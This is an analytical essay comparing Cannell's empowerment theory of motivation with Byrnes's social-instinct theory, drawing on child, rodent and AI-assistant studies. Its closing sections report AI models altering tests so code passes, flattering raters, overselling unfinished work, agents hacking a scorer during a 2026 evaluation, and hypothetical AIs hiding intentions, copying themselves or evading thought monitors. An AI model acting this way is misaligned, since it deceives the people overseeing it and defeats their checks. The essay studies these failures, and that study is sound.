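Alison Gopnik's group, which also worked on the Crafter study, has tested control more directly. In *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025), children and adults chose between machines that changed objects in different ways. The results from some machines varied reliably with what the person did, while the results from others varied at random. Among participants who had to make objects bigger in one test, 73% of children and 80% of adults chose the machine that controlled size.

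The study proposes that children gain control by working out what causes what, and use that control to learn more about causes. This is a plausible account of how curiosity and empowerment could develop together without either having to come first.

But when people chose a machine to play with, both children and adults shifted towards the random one. This fits poorly with the behavioural empowerment hypothesis, which is about behaviour without a specific goal. People preferred control more strongly when they had a goal, and choosing a reliable machine for a job doesn't require any special liking for control. Some who played with the random machine may have hoped to find a way to control it, though, so the result doesn't rule out empowerment as a longer-term aim.

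Researchers can also define influence in ways that give conflicting results. Babies learn that kicking can make a mobile above their cot move. *Infants and Mobiles* argues that a common measure of control misses this influence when kicking makes the mobile's movement less predictable. A measure based on whether the mobile moves differently when the baby kicks can detect it. The comparison uses simulations, but it shows that a baby could fail one test of sensitivity to control and pass another.

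### Acting as if and being driven

A model that predicts people's choices well shows that they act as if they were maximising a certain quantity, but not that their brains calculate that quantity or that they want it. For example, someone saving money to visit their family may look as if they want more options, but they give up those options when they buy the ticket.

This problem is worse when rival objectives make the same predictions. In Matusch's data, variety and information gain correlate at 0.95, so an agent that scored well on one nearly always scored well on the other. In Crafter, players who saw more also tended to gain more control. This is partly due to the games. In Little Alchemy, players can only make new elements, and hunger and loneliness play no part. Brändle and colleagues reasonably argue that a successful game has to suit people's intuitions, but a game that suits explorers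 doesn't show how much exploration matters to people in the rest of their lives.

In *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans*, volunteers chose between pictures that could earn them rewards. The model that best fitted their choices gave unfamiliar pictures a small bonus. Activity rose with this bonus in an area of the lower striatum that also responds to reward. This is better evidence that novelty itself is rewarding than the choices alone, although it doesn't prove that the activity causes the choices. None of the empowerment studies described here looked for a similar signal.

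A brain signal for empowerment wouldn't show that the drive is innate, either. Adults have spent years learning that control is useful, and may value it for that reason, much as Byrnes likes having money.

### An experiment that would separate them

In a better experiment, the objectives would predict different choices. Suppose children try four booths until they know what each one offers, then choose one and stay there for ten minutes. They have to stay because a child who could leave and use another booth's buttons would have much the same options in every booth.

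| Booth | Empowerment, one press | Information gain | Who should choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight buttons that each light a different lamp, already familiar | 3 bits | None | A child seeking empowerment |
| Lights that follow a rule the child hasn't yet worked out and can't affect | 0 | High until learned | A child seeking information |
| New pictures in random order | 0 | Almost none | A child seeking novelty or surprise |
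| A familiar film of a friend talking | 0 | None | A child with a drive towards people |

A single choice would be weak evidence, because a child might just like lamps. The researchers should vary one feature at a time. Raising the number of buttons and lamps from 8 to 64 would double the empowerment from 3 bits to 6. If empowerment is itself rewarding, children should choose that booth more often, even after the lamps have become boring. Replacing the friend with moving shapes should matter only to a child with a social drive.

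Cannell and Byrnes would both have to state their predictions before the test. Otherwise, Cannell could count almost any choice as support, because he thinks evolution used curiosity and fun as approximations to empowerment. Byrnes could likewise add pressing buttons to his list of drives if the lamps proved popular.

To find out whether a liking for control is innate, researchers would need animals that had never benefited from it. They could start with Justin Wood's chambers, where chicks grow up surrounded by screens. Some chicks would see displays that responded to their movements, and others would see recordings of the same displays. Both groups would get food, warmth and company in the same way. If chicks from both groups then preferred a new display that they could control, they would have a liking for control that they hadn't learned from its rewards.

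## Empathy and concern for others

Cannell claims that empowerment explains what people want, except for empathy, love and altruism, so he needs another explanation for why people care how others are doing. Byrnes thinks a few innate circuits make other people's feelings pleasant or unpleasant to us. Cannell suggests building an AI that maximises someone else's empowerment instead of its own, though he doesn't offer this as an account of the brain. Both ideas involve empathy in a broad sense, because another's state or prospects change what an agent finds rewarding.

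### How a brain might register someone else's feelings

No nerve carries another person's pain into the brain. People infer it from a face or a phone call, using learned concepts that the genome can't locate. Byrnes puzzled over this from 2019 until 2024, when he proposed an answer in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. Suppose Ann notices that her friend Zoe looks miserable. On his account, this happens in her brain:

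1. Innate detectors in the brainstem respond to Zoe's face, voice or walk. They switch on a signal in the steering subsystem (the hypothalamus and brainstem) that means roughly "I am thinking of another human". Learned predictors can later switch on the same signal when Ann only thinks about Zoe.
2. Ann's attention jumps to Zoe and, for a fraction of a second, leaves the sensations of her own body.
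3. The part of her cortex that normally models her own feelings settles on whatever feeling best fits her current thought. Because she is thinking about Zoe, it represents misery.
4. A predictor that learned from Ann's own feelings responds to this pattern and sends a signal of displeasure to the steering subsystem. The signal from step 1 is on, so the steering subsystem treats the displeasure as Zoe's.
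5. The steering subsystem turns this into a reward or a punishment for Ann. The result depends on whether she regards Zoe as a friend or an enemy, and on how important the encounter feels.

Byrnes draws this as a circuit and gives no equation, but a simple version of the last step would be

reward = arousal × friendship × the other person's apparent pleasure

Friendship runs from −1 for a hated enemy to +1 for a close friend. Arousal, a brief rise in alertness, runs from 0 to 1. If Zoe's apparent pleasure is −0.5 and Ann's arousal is 0.8, Ann's reward is −0.4 if Zoe is a close friend and +0.4 if Zoe is a hated enemy. One circuit could therefore produce both compassion and spite. Differences in arousal would explain why someone who likes both his boss and his neighbour reacts more strongly to his boss's moods.

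But when Ann thinks about Zoe's pain, she isn't in pain herself, so an ordinary learning rule would treat the step 4 predictor's output as a mistake. With the rule from the noodle soup example and a learning rate of 0.5, a prediction of 1 would fall to 0.5, then 0.25, and after ten such thoughts to less than 0.001. Ann would learn to distinguish Zoe's pain from her own and stop reacting to it. To avoid this, Byrnes proposes that the predictor learns only while a person is attending to her own body. His theory depends on this switch, but he doesn't know how the brain would implement it. He is confident about the detectors and the predictors, but calls the specific social circuits speculative and "oversimplified at best".

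### Sympathy and the wish for approval

Byrnes thinks the same circuit also makes people want to be liked. Ann's innate detectors respond strongly when someone makes eye contact with her or walks up and says "hey", and that person is usually thinking about her at the time. If the circuit fires mostly at such moments, she will learn to want people to feel good when they think about her, not just to feel good in general.

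In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes divides the circuit's output into four kinds of reward:

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: I want them to be happy | Approval: I want them to think well of me |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude: I want them to suffer | Provocation: I want to pick a fight |

Approval matters most when it comes from someone who seems important. Byrnes says his nine-year-old son longed to impress his parents but hardly cared that a four-year-old visitor idolised him. He also uses the circuit to explain why some people feel much more sympathy than desire for approval. People who find eye contact overwhelming, as many autistic people do, may avoid it and so have fewer of the experiences that teach a desire for approval. He predicts the opposite imbalance in thrill-seekers, who may react only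 to strong signals such as eye contact, but he hasn't checked this.

Sympathy can lead people to ignore suffering as well as relieve it. Someone upset by a friend's misery can help, but can also look away, decide that the friend doesn't matter much, or find a reason to believe that the friend is fine. Byrnes thinks the wish for approval helps keep people from ignoring suffering, since most of us enjoy the thought of being seen as kind. It also restrains sympathy that goes too far. For example, sympathy alone gives Ann some reason to slip a harmless antidepressant into Zoe's drink, but the wish for approval discourages her because Zoe would be furious to find out.

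A reader of Byrnes's work doubted that approval could explain why people punish those who break social norms, because punishment earns approval only if onlookers already take it as a sign of support for the norm. Byrnes answered that ordinary quarrels could have come first. If Alice wants pizza and her sister argues for sushi, Alice may get angry for reasons unrelated to approval. Everyone learns from this that people get angry at what they dislike, and can then use anger to show which side they are on. This is plausible, but Byrnes admits he hasn't worked out how a disagreement turns a friend into an enemy.

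### Rats that help other rats

In *Empathy and Pro-Social Behavior in Rats*, Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason (2011) put a rat in an arena with a cage-mate shut in a narrow tube that only the free rat could open. Over 12 days, 23 of 30 rats learned to open it, compared with 5 of 40 in control groups, such as those with an empty tube. When a second tube held chocolate, the rats typically opened both and left some of the chocolate for their cage-mates.

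The free rats may simply have wanted company. Alan Silberberg and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Desire for social contact, not empathy, may explain "rescue" behavior in rats*. The free rats became slower to open the door when it let the trapped rat out into a separate space, and sped up once opening it brought the two together. But in 2020 Stewart Cox and Carmela Reichel reported that rats would pull a chain to release a cage-mate from a pool of water even when the two remained apart. The desire for company probably explains some of the helping, but it can't easily explain why rats helped when they stayed separated.

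In a later experiment, *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience* (2014), Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues found that rats freed strangers of their own strain but not strangers of an unfamiliar one. After living with a single rat of the other strain for two weeks, they also freed strangers of that strain. Rats raised from birth with another strain helped members of that strain but not of their own. So rats have to learn whom to help, which fits Byrnes's friendship setting well because he expects experience to change it. It would also fit a theory in which rats learn all of their concern for others.

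Anxiety also seems to affect whether rats help. In another experiment by the same group, rats given a sedative that reduces anxiety still opened a tube containing chocolate but were much less likely to free a trapped rat. Byrnes's multiplier predicts this, since a calm rat would feel little punishment from another's distress. However, the rats that helped may have been trying to end their own discomfort at an alarming noise or smell, without representing how the other rat felt.

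Byrnes concedes that rats could help one another without his circuit. He cites a 2015 experiment in which Cristina Márquez and colleagues let rats choose between two arms of a maze. Both arms gave the chooser food, but only one also fed a partner. The rats tended to choose the arm that fed them both, provided the partner had shown that it wanted food. Byrnes suggests that a contented rat might make a certain squeak that other rats find innately rewarding. Researchers could test this by playing the squeak when no partner is present. If rats work just as hard for a recording, they don't need to infer another rat's feelings.

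Recordings from rat brains show something like the overlap that Byrnes's theory requires. In *Emotional Mirror Neurons in the Rat's Anterior Cingulate Cortex* (2019), Maria Carrillo and colleagues found neurons that responded both when a rat was in pain and when it saw another rat get a shock. Suppressing the anterior cingulate cortex made rats freeze less when another rat was shocked, but not when they heard a sound that warned of a shock to themselves. Byrnes had guessed that the predictor in step 4 was in this area or nearby. But freezing is not a way of helping the other rat, and the recordings don't show whether the neurons' activity became a reward or a punishment for the rat.

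Some rodents also comfort one another. In *Oxytocin-dependent consolation behavior in rodents*, James Burkett and colleagues (2016) separated pairs of prairie voles and gave one of each pair mild shocks. When the pair was reunited, the unshocked vole groomed its partner more than usual, but it didn't do this for a stressed stranger. Blocking receptors for the hormone oxytocin in the anterior cingulate cortex stopped the extra grooming. Meadow voles, a closely related but less social species, showed no such response, which suggests an inherited difference in the drive to comfort others.

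### Social circuits in the hypothalamus

The hypothalamus contains circuits for dealing with other animals. In 2011, Dayu Lin and colleagues used light to activate neurons in one part of it in male mice, which then attacked females and even an inflated glove. Annegret Falkner and colleagues (2016) later trained males to poke their noses into a port for the chance to attack a weaker male. Suppressing the same region made them less eager, and stimulating it made them more eager. So this region can trigger a fixed pattern of attack and also affect what a mouse works for.

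Byrnes looked for evidence that rodents can be spiteful in a flexible way and found none either way. Falkner's mice come close to showing such spite, but they were working for the chance to fight. To show it, a mouse would have to make an enemy suffer in some other way, for example by choosing the arm of a maze that takes away the enemy's food.

Parenting seems to involve separate brain pathways for the motivation to reach young and the act of caring for them. Johannes Kohl and colleagues (2018), in *Functional circuit architecture underlying parental behaviour*, studied a group of hypothalamic neurons that are active when mice care for pups. Activating the branch that leads to the midbrain's dopamine region made mice more willing to climb a barrier to reach pups, while activating another branch made them groom the pups more. This matches Byrnes's view that the steering subsystem sends out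 rewards as well as reflexes, and it shows that genes can build a motive to care for others. But a mouse could find pups rewarding without registering how they feel, so the finding supports the general type of circuit but not the compassion circuit itself.

As far as Byrnes knows, nobody has found the neurons that would signal when a person is thinking of another human or record whether someone is a friend. He suggests first finding an innate face detector in the brainstem, then tracing its outputs and studying each target. A full wiring map of a mouse brain would make this much easier.

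### What psychopathy can tell us

Psychopathy is a pattern of callousness, shallow emotion and lack of guilt that psychologists usually assess with a checklist developed by Robert Hare. Many people with it can tell what others are feeling well enough to manipulate them, so understanding how someone feels isn't enough to make a person care about it.

Byrnes suspects that the basic cause of psychopathy is low physiological arousal. In his circuit, arousal multiplies the response to other people's feelings, so low arousal would weaken both sympathy and the wish for approval but leave hunger and other nonsocial drives normal. Sweating is a common measure of arousal, and people with psychopathic traits do sweat less on average in response to unpleasant events, but the difference is small.

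Attention may explain the results better. Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) showed films of hands caressing, hitting or rejecting one another to 18 offenders with psychopathy and 26 other men. The offenders showed less activity in brain areas that respond when a person is touched or feels emotion themselves. When the researchers asked them to try to feel what the people in the films felt, most of this difference disappeared. Joseph Newman and colleagues (2010) had found something similar for fear. Prisoners with psychopathy were less startled than others when they focused on something other than a threat, but reacted normally when they focused on the threat.

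These results fit part of Byrnes's account, because his circuit requires attention to jump to the other person without effort. They are harder to reconcile with low arousal as the basic cause, since a weak multiplier should stay weak even when the person pays attention. James Blair has proposed a third explanation, that people with psychopathy respond too little to signs of fear and sadness in others and so never learn to find harming people unpleasant.

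Cruelty is a further problem for the multiplier. People with more psychopathic traits tend to report enjoying callous treatment of others more and friendly contact less. If low arousal weakened the whole circuit, it should weaken spite as much as compassion. Byrnes attributes some of this behaviour to a separate drive to be feared. But in his sketch, arousal also multiplies that drive, so he would need to explain why low arousal doesn't weaken it too.

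Concern for a particular person can also be learned. USC Dornsife reports an experiment in which people received rewards when someone else was happy. They came to care more about that person, and still did after the rewards stopped. Byrnes argues that a learned desire fades once it no longer predicts reward, so if this concern were purely learned, it should eventually disappear. On his account, good experiences with someone also lead the brain to treat them more as a "friend", and the innate circuit then sustains the concern. A follow-up lasting months could help decide between these explanations.

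### Cannell's argument for empowering others

In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell argues that a selfish AI and an altruistic one could have nearly the same design. He says at least one of these statements must be true:

1. Agents with different goals don't all seek empowerment in realistic environments.
2. An approximate drive for empowerment isn't useful for AGI.
3. AGI won't learn models of itself and others.
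4. The only difference between a selfish AGI and an altruistic one is whose empowerment it maximises.

Cannell thinks the first three are false, which leaves the fourth. A selfish AGI and an altruistic one would both predict what might happen after each plan and locate the agents in that future. The selfish AGI would then estimate how much influence it had itself, and the altruistic one would estimate how much somebody else had. Cannell calls this a form of the golden rule, because the altruistic AGI does for a person what it would want done for itself if it were that person and cared about the long term.

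The third statement is the easiest to reject. An AGI that works with people will need to predict them, and Cannell points out that its model of itself is a natural starting point for doing so. A chess program, for example, predicts its opponent's moves with the same model it uses to choose its own. The first two statements are harder to reject, because the power-seeking theorems depend on strong assumptions and an AI may not need a general empowerment score.

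Even if all three are false, the fourth doesn't follow. Suppose one AI wants to make paperclips and another wants people to be healthy. Both may begin by acquiring money and computers, as instrumental convergence predicts, but one later uses them to make paperclips and the other to build hospitals. Neither has empowerment as its final goal, so the paperclip maker's goal contains no "my empowerment" term that a programmer could replace with "others' empowerment". Cannell's argument works only for an AGI that developers have built to maximise an empowerment score.

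Even in such an AGI, changing whose empowerment it maximises might be difficult. An AI has direct access to its own commands and can see what they do, but to empower a person, it has to work out which of the person's movements count as actions and which of their effects the person can notice or use. Byrnes illustrates the difficulty by asking how someone would spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle. He understands empowerment in the everyday sense but still can't answer. He expects an AI that learned the concept from everyday examples of people helping one another to have similar trouble in unfamiliar situations.

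### Assistants that increase people's options

Cannell's best evidence that the idea can work comes from *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021), in which Tim Franzmeyer, Mateusz Malinowski and João Henriques trained an assistant to help another agent, the leader. The assistant never learned what the leader wanted. Its reward depended on roughly how many states the leader could reach within a set number of steps, a simple stand-in for empowerment. In a small grid world, the assistant opened a door for the leader and got out of the way when the leader needed to pass through a tunnel to reach a large reward.

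The assistant was trying to increase the leader's choices, but with a shorter planning horizon it stood in the tunnel's entrance and kept the leader from going in, which was the choice that mattered. On a grid, an agent in the middle of a long tunnel can reach only 5 cells within two steps, compared with 13 in the open. An assistant that looks two steps ahead will therefore treat the tunnel as a trap, whatever lies at the far end.

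Yuqing Du and colleagues (2020) had already tried the idea with people in *Assistance via Empowerment*. Participants steered a simulated spacecraft towards a landing site while an assistant adjusted their commands. The researchers added an estimate of the pilot's empowerment to the assistant's ordinary reward. This can help when the assistant isn't told where the pilot wants to land, because a stable craft is easier to steer anywhere. But a craft can go to many places only while it is in the air, so the assistant prevented landing altogether when empowerment had too much weight.

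Vivek Myers and colleagues (2024) made the estimate practical for more complicated settings in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. They trained a network to recognise which later states tend to follow a person's actions, and rewarded the assistant when those actions had more influence. Like Matusch's measure, this counts only the influence people actually use. The assistant did better than earlier methods in a grid world with obstacles, and worked in a version of Overcooked, a game where two players cook together. The people were simulated, so these tests don't show how the assistant would respond to someone who gets annoyed, changes their mind or asks it to stop.

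*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Evan Ellis and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for language models called Empower and applies it to an assistant that suggests code while someone is programming. A model estimates how predictable the next pieces of code are, and the assistant learns to write the predictable part and then stop. Suppose the model gives the next four pieces probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. The probability of the whole suggestion is then 0.95 after one piece, 0.86 after two, 0.77 after three and 0.15 after four. With a cutoff of 0.5, the assistant would write three pieces and leave the fourth, where there is a real decision to make, to the programmer.

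In a test with 18 people, 14 (78%) preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. If they had chosen at random, the chance of at least 14 preferring it would be about 1.5%. They also accepted its suggestions at a 31% higher rate. The assistant made 38% fewer suggestions, so part of its advantage may come from suggesting less often and at easier moments. The test is still the most direct evidence that people like help designed this way. But finishing predictable code is a very limited kind of empowerment, and the test can't show how an assistant would behave if it could change a person's income, home or friendships.

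Helping one person can harm another. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025), by Claire Yang, Maya Cakmak and Max Kleiman-Weiner, introduces Disempower-Grid, a set of small worlds containing one assistant and more than one person. Assistants trained to increase one person's empowerment often reduced another person's influence and rewards, for example by leaving obstacles in their way. Training the assistant to increase everyone's empowerment reduced this harm, but the person it was meant to help then earned less reward.

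Counting everyone also raises the question of how to add up their options. If an assistant simply adds the bits, it will see no difference between giving two people four options each and giving one person 16 and the other just one:

log₂ 4 + log₂ 4 = log₂ 16 + log₂ 1 = 4 bits

Most people would think the difference important. An assistant would need some further rule about fairness, and empowerment doesn't provide one.

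### When people want something other than options

People often want fewer options. A gambler may ask a casino to ban him, and a couple may marry partly because it makes leaving harder. An assistant that maximised the gambler's options would help him get back in. The ban probably increases his options over the long term, because he will have more money, but people may value marriage or raising children even if these leave them with less freedom for the rest of their lives.

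Cannell accepts that children are a problem for his proposal. He says an AI empowering a few specific people might try to end reproduction, because children use resources that could otherwise increase those people's power. He thinks an AI that served humanity more broadly would be less likely to do this. If he is right, the AI's treatment of reproduction would depend on how it defined the group it served.

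Cannell's suggestion that the AI learn short-term wishes from human data removes part of the proposal's appeal. He says at the start of his essay that a safe AI won't need a detailed and accurate model of human values, but it will need much of that model if it has to know when a person would rather enjoy something now than save for later.

Many people worry that maximising any measure will eventually distort what it was supposed to represent, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Cannell replies that instrumental convergence makes empowerment unusually safe from this problem, and that a poor approximation of it would hamper a selfish AI just as much as an altruistic one. But a selfish AI that misjudges its own power will fail at things it tries to do, so it will either correct the mistake or become less dangerous. An altruistic AI can misjudge a person's power and remain highly capable while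 that person suffers the consequences.

Byrnes also asks why the AI wouldn't change the person. It could spend Monday earning money to give them on Tuesday, or spend Monday brainwashing them to be more ambitious, so that they earned more for the rest of their life. Most of us would welcome the money and be horrified by the brainwashing, but Byrnes can't see how the objective would distinguish the two. Cannell answers that an AI more capable than people would find it easier to earn the money itself. That may be right, but the objective would still allow brainwashing whenever it became the easier method. Cannell also expects the AI to eventually change people's minds in some ways, and thinks such changes would probably be in their long-term interest.

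### Choosing whom to care about

Both mechanisms have to pick out the right beings. In Byrnes's account, people do this with innate detectors for cues such as faces, voices and gentle touch, and with learned predictors that extend concern to people who aren't present. The process can leave out beings that suffer, as when people ignored the suffering of slaves, and include objects that don't, as when children worry about their teddy bears. Some adults care about the feelings of flies, which others find absurd.

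In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes considers how developers could copy this in an AI. They could train detectors for human faces and speech with existing methods. The AI would also need concepts of human emotions, and developers would have to find and label those concepts inside its network so that the reward function could use them. He has only partial ideas for how to do this. He would tune the detectors to people and not to animals, assuming that most people want animals treated well and that the AI would respect their wishes. But, as he acknowledges, people mainly want this when they don't have to give anything up for it, so animals would have much weaker protection.

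An AI that maximised others' empowerment would need to recognise agents instead of feelings. Cannell suggests looking for systems whose actions have a lasting influence on the world, and says that the AI might then serve animals, aliens or even the Earth. He thinks a broad definition of agents is more robust. But a large company has far more influence than a newborn baby, and a person in intensive care may have almost none. The AI could reasonably try to increase the baby's future influence. If the patient is dying, there may be no future influence to increase, though sympathy would still give an agent a reason to relieve the patient's pain.

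## What would motivate advanced AI

As far as is publicly known, none of the leading AI models has anything like Byrnes's social circuits, and no developer trains them to maximise other people's empowerment. Whatever aims these models have come from the text they learned from and the rewards they received in later training. If developers keep to this method, advanced AI will begin by imitating people. If it instead learns mostly from its own experience, its motives will depend much more on a reward function that someone must design. Arguments about one of these kinds of system often don't hold for the other.

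### What training rewards

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. Each token adds

loss = −log p(token)

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The model does best by matching the writer, whether the writer was kind or cruel. Developers then fine-tune it with the same loss on a smaller set of chosen examples.

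Many also train on human preferences. People compare two answers, and a common method fits a score r to their choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose people choose a flattering answer over a blunt one 60% of the time. The flattering answer then scores higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Without other constraints, training a model for the highest score would make it flatter everyone, including the 40% who preferred bluntness.

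In mathematics and programming, a program can score a model's work. It might give 1 if code passes a set of tests and 0 if it fails. Suppose a model can fix a hard bug properly in 20% of attempts but can make its code pass by altering the tests in 50%. Tampering then earns an average score of 0.5, compared with 0.2 for fixing the bug. Where no program can check the result, developers may have another language model score it against written criteria.

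In *Four LLM loss functions → four flavors of LLM misalignment* (2026), Byrnes links each kind of training to a typical failure:

| What training rewards | Typical failure | Byrnes's example |
|---|---|---|
| Matching human text | Any human vice | Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which urged a journalist to leave his wife |
| Human approval | Flattery | OpenAI's GPT-4o |
| Passing an automatic check | Doing anything that satisfies the check | Agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models |
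| Approval from another model | Trickery where the judge is easy to fool | Models that oversell unfinished work |

He relies on other people's reports for much of this, and he describes behaviour, not the motives behind it. One reader objected that imitation doesn't explain why the Bing chatbot behaved so much worse than other models of its time, which had presumably also been trained on text about jealous and spiteful people. Imitation may make a model able to act jealously or spitefully without determining whether it does.

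The effects of different training stages also mix. If developers fine-tune a new model on transcripts from a model that learned to exploit automatic checks, the new model can learn to exploit them through imitation alone.

### Evidence about the goals that result

Fine-tuning can change much more than the behaviour it targets. In the original experiment on "emergent misalignment", researchers fine-tuned a model on insecure code, and it began to show a range of human vices. Owain Evans, who works on this problem, described a stranger case in an interview with Qureshi (2026). His team's training data included facts such as a person's favourite soup and composer. The model inferred that the person was Adolf Hitler and started identifying as him, although the data would have passed a very thorough safety audit.

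The model seems to have learned what kind of person would give such answers and then adopted the rest of that person's character. This supports Cannell's view that data shape character. Evans thinks good behaviour might spread the same way. But if a small set of harmless-looking facts can replace a model's character, the original character wasn't very secure.

Other failures look more like a response to being judged. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reports in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) that models play down problems, stop early and claim to have finished, mostly on larger and harder tasks. Byrnes thinks this happens because a model judging hard work is easier to fool, so training rewards more trickery there. A judge that reads ordinary language can still follow the sense of an instruction, so he doesn't expect this training to produce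 the absurdly literal behaviour that automatic checks can.

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 provides some of the best evidence about automatic checks. OpenAI's agents were taking a test of hacking skill. Early accounts, including The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, reported that the agents had broken in to steal the solutions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR, which evaluates AI systems. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), concluded instead that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the automatic scorer worked.

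According to Redwood Research's summary, the attack grew out of group projects to fool or tamper with the scorer. Some agents risked failing their own task by joining experiments to get information for the others. An agent that cared only about its own score would normally avoid that risk, unless it expected to benefit from the results. The agents may have been partly imitating human teamwork. At least one agent refused to join in, and it called another agent's activity malicious in a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion of the investigation.

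The investigators inferred these motives from what the agents wrote and did. Even agents trying to work out the scorer may have had different reasons, perhaps because they wanted a high score or because they saw the scorer as another system to hack in a hacking test. Researchers could test this by telling some agents that their scores were already final. If those agents lost interest in the scorer, they probably wanted a high score. METR has asked companies to investigate which motives lay behind such incidents and how training produced them.

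Advanced AI may not have a single motive. Byrnes expects a model trained with both programs and other models as judges to work out which kind of judge it faces, then exploit a program's literal rules or try to trick a judging model. If he is right, a model's good behaviour with one kind of judge is weak evidence of how it would behave with another.

### Rewards taken from the world

Silver and Sutton, who want AI to learn mainly from the results of its own actions, object that human raters usually judge an AI's answer before anyone knows its consequences. An AI that depends on such ratings can't discover good strategies that the raters fail to appreciate. They would reward measured results instead, and let a neural network choose and combine the measurements to suit each user's goal. In the simplest version,

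reward = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where the x's are measurements and the w's are their weights. For someone who wants to get fitter, the measurements might be heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. The network would adjust the weights according to how satisfied the user was.

They think this could make AI safer. An agent rewarded for making paperclips might cause alarm long before it used up the Earth's resources, and the reward could change in response. They concede that people would have fewer chances to intervene in what such agents do, that non-human reasoning might be harder to interpret, and that nothing guarantees perfect alignment.

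Byrnes replied in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees that powerful AI will probably learn mainly from experience, but thinks the proposed rewards would be disastrous. His first objection is specification gaming, in which an agent earns reward in a way its designers didn't intend. Suppose good coaching gets the user to walk 10,000 steps a day, but attaching the step counter to a paint shaker records 100,000. Halving the weight on steps halves the reward for both, so the shaker still earns more.

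More generally, if a bad plan scores higher than a good one on every measurement, no set of positive weights will favour the good plan. Adding a measurement of the user's distress helps only if the AI can't fake or control that too. Byrnes expects that a sufficiently capable AI could drug people to sleep or force them to report that they are happy. He calls the choice among 100 such measurements a "100-dimensional snake pit" because he thinks every combination leads to a dangerous outcome.

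Byrnes's conclusion depends on the AI being able to game all the measurements at once. Today's agents usually can't, so designers can find a signal that exposes the cheating and add it to the reward. He grants that this correction works well now and will for some time. It fails once an AI can foresee the correction and plan around it, for example by hiding its intentions or copying itself to another computer.

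His second objection, known as goal misgeneralisation, would apply even to a perfect reward. An agent plans using a learned estimate of value, which can differ from the actual reward in unfamiliar situations. Many people avoid addictive drugs that they would find rewarding because they don't want to become addicts, and some people with an addiction take medicine that blocks the pleasure. This is sensible for the person, but a programmer would be alarmed if an AI altered its own reward function for similar reasons. Training corrects the estimate only after the agent has acted, which may be too late.

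A reward that covers only the next hour would give an AI less reason to seize power. Silver's colleagues at Google DeepMind were studying MONA, a method that discourages long-term plans that people don't understand. Byrnes thinks MONA would limit the AI too much, and he agrees with Silver and Sutton that AGI will probably need long-term goals.

Correcting these systems may already be harder than he expected. In the discussion of his 2025 essay, he predicted that companies would very soon fix the dishonesty of o3, an OpenAI model released that year, without new ideas. Companies may have fixed particular habits, but the failures he listed in 2026 show that dishonesty and cheating were still a problem.

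### Why Byrnes expects indifference to people

An AI could game its reward without harming anyone, but Byrnes argues that it would also be ruthless. His argument starts with the difference between learning a fact and coming to want something. In his example, someone who sees a man queue for ice cream learns what the man wants and how to get ice cream, but has no reason to join the queue unless they already like ice cream. Most people also feel some desire to copy others, especially people they admire. Byrnes attributes this to innate social drives, which an AI wouldn't have unless somebody built them in.

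Such an AI could understand people very well and still care about them only when they affected its reward. It would cooperate when doing so increased its reward. If that were the case in 95% of situations, Byrnes thinks the AI would learn to recognise the other 5% rather than form a general habit of being good. Because of instrumental convergence, it would also have reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off.

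He doesn't make the same claim about language models, because imitation gives them human habits without requiring them to want anything. A model trained on people's polite answers becomes more likely to answer politely. He therefore accepts a model's kind behavior as some evidence that it isn't secretly callous, though he expects this evidence to weaken as developers reward performance more heavily.

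One reader of Byrnes's work argued that today's AI already shows that intelligence doesn't have to look like ruthless optimisation. Imitation is a good explanation of why language models might be an exception, but a system could also combine imitation with learning by trial and error. Silver and Sutton give the example of AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated another 100 million. Nobody knows whether a character learned from human text would persist with a similar ratio of self-generated to human data in an agent that also earned money or ran a company.

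The first half of Byrnes's argument has much better evidence than the second. Reinforcement learning agents have often gamed their rewards, including one in a boat-racing game that scored points by going in circles instead of finishing the race. But that program had no concept of people, so its behavior couldn't show whether it cared about them. The prediction of deliberate betrayal comes from reasoning about how the algorithms work, and nobody has yet built the kind of agent it describes.

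### A field of reward-function design

The reward function is a tiny part of an agent's code, but if AlphaZero's rewards for winning and losing were swapped, the same program would learn to be extremely good at losing. Byrnes complains in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning typically devotes a few paragraphs to what to reward and the rest to how to maximise that reward. He thinks neuroscientists have also neglected the innate rewards of the hypothalamus and brainstem.

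His example of the difficulty is a penalty for lying. A program can apply the penalty only when it detects a lie, so in practice it penalises getting caught. If lying gains the agent 1 point, getting caught costs 5 and the chance of getting caught is p, the average result of a lie is

1 − 5p

Lying pays whenever p is below 0.2. The agent can avoid the penalty by telling the truth or by becoming a better liar.

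He thinks the human brain has a kind of reward that could partly avoid this problem, because innate circuits respond to what a person is thinking as well as what they do. For example, someone can feel guilty about a lie that nobody will discover. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), he treats human social instincts as proof that a reward function can produce an agent that isn't ruthless. But if an AI's reward depended on its thoughts, it might learn to think in ways that the system monitoring those thoughts would miss.

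Some existing research on reward design supports Byrnes's complaint. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* applied eight simple checks to reward functions from leading publications on self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* reports that experts usually design rewards through ad hoc experiments. Other researchers try to infer what people want from how they behave. When a reader asked how this work fitted in, Byrnes said the field of reward design should include it.

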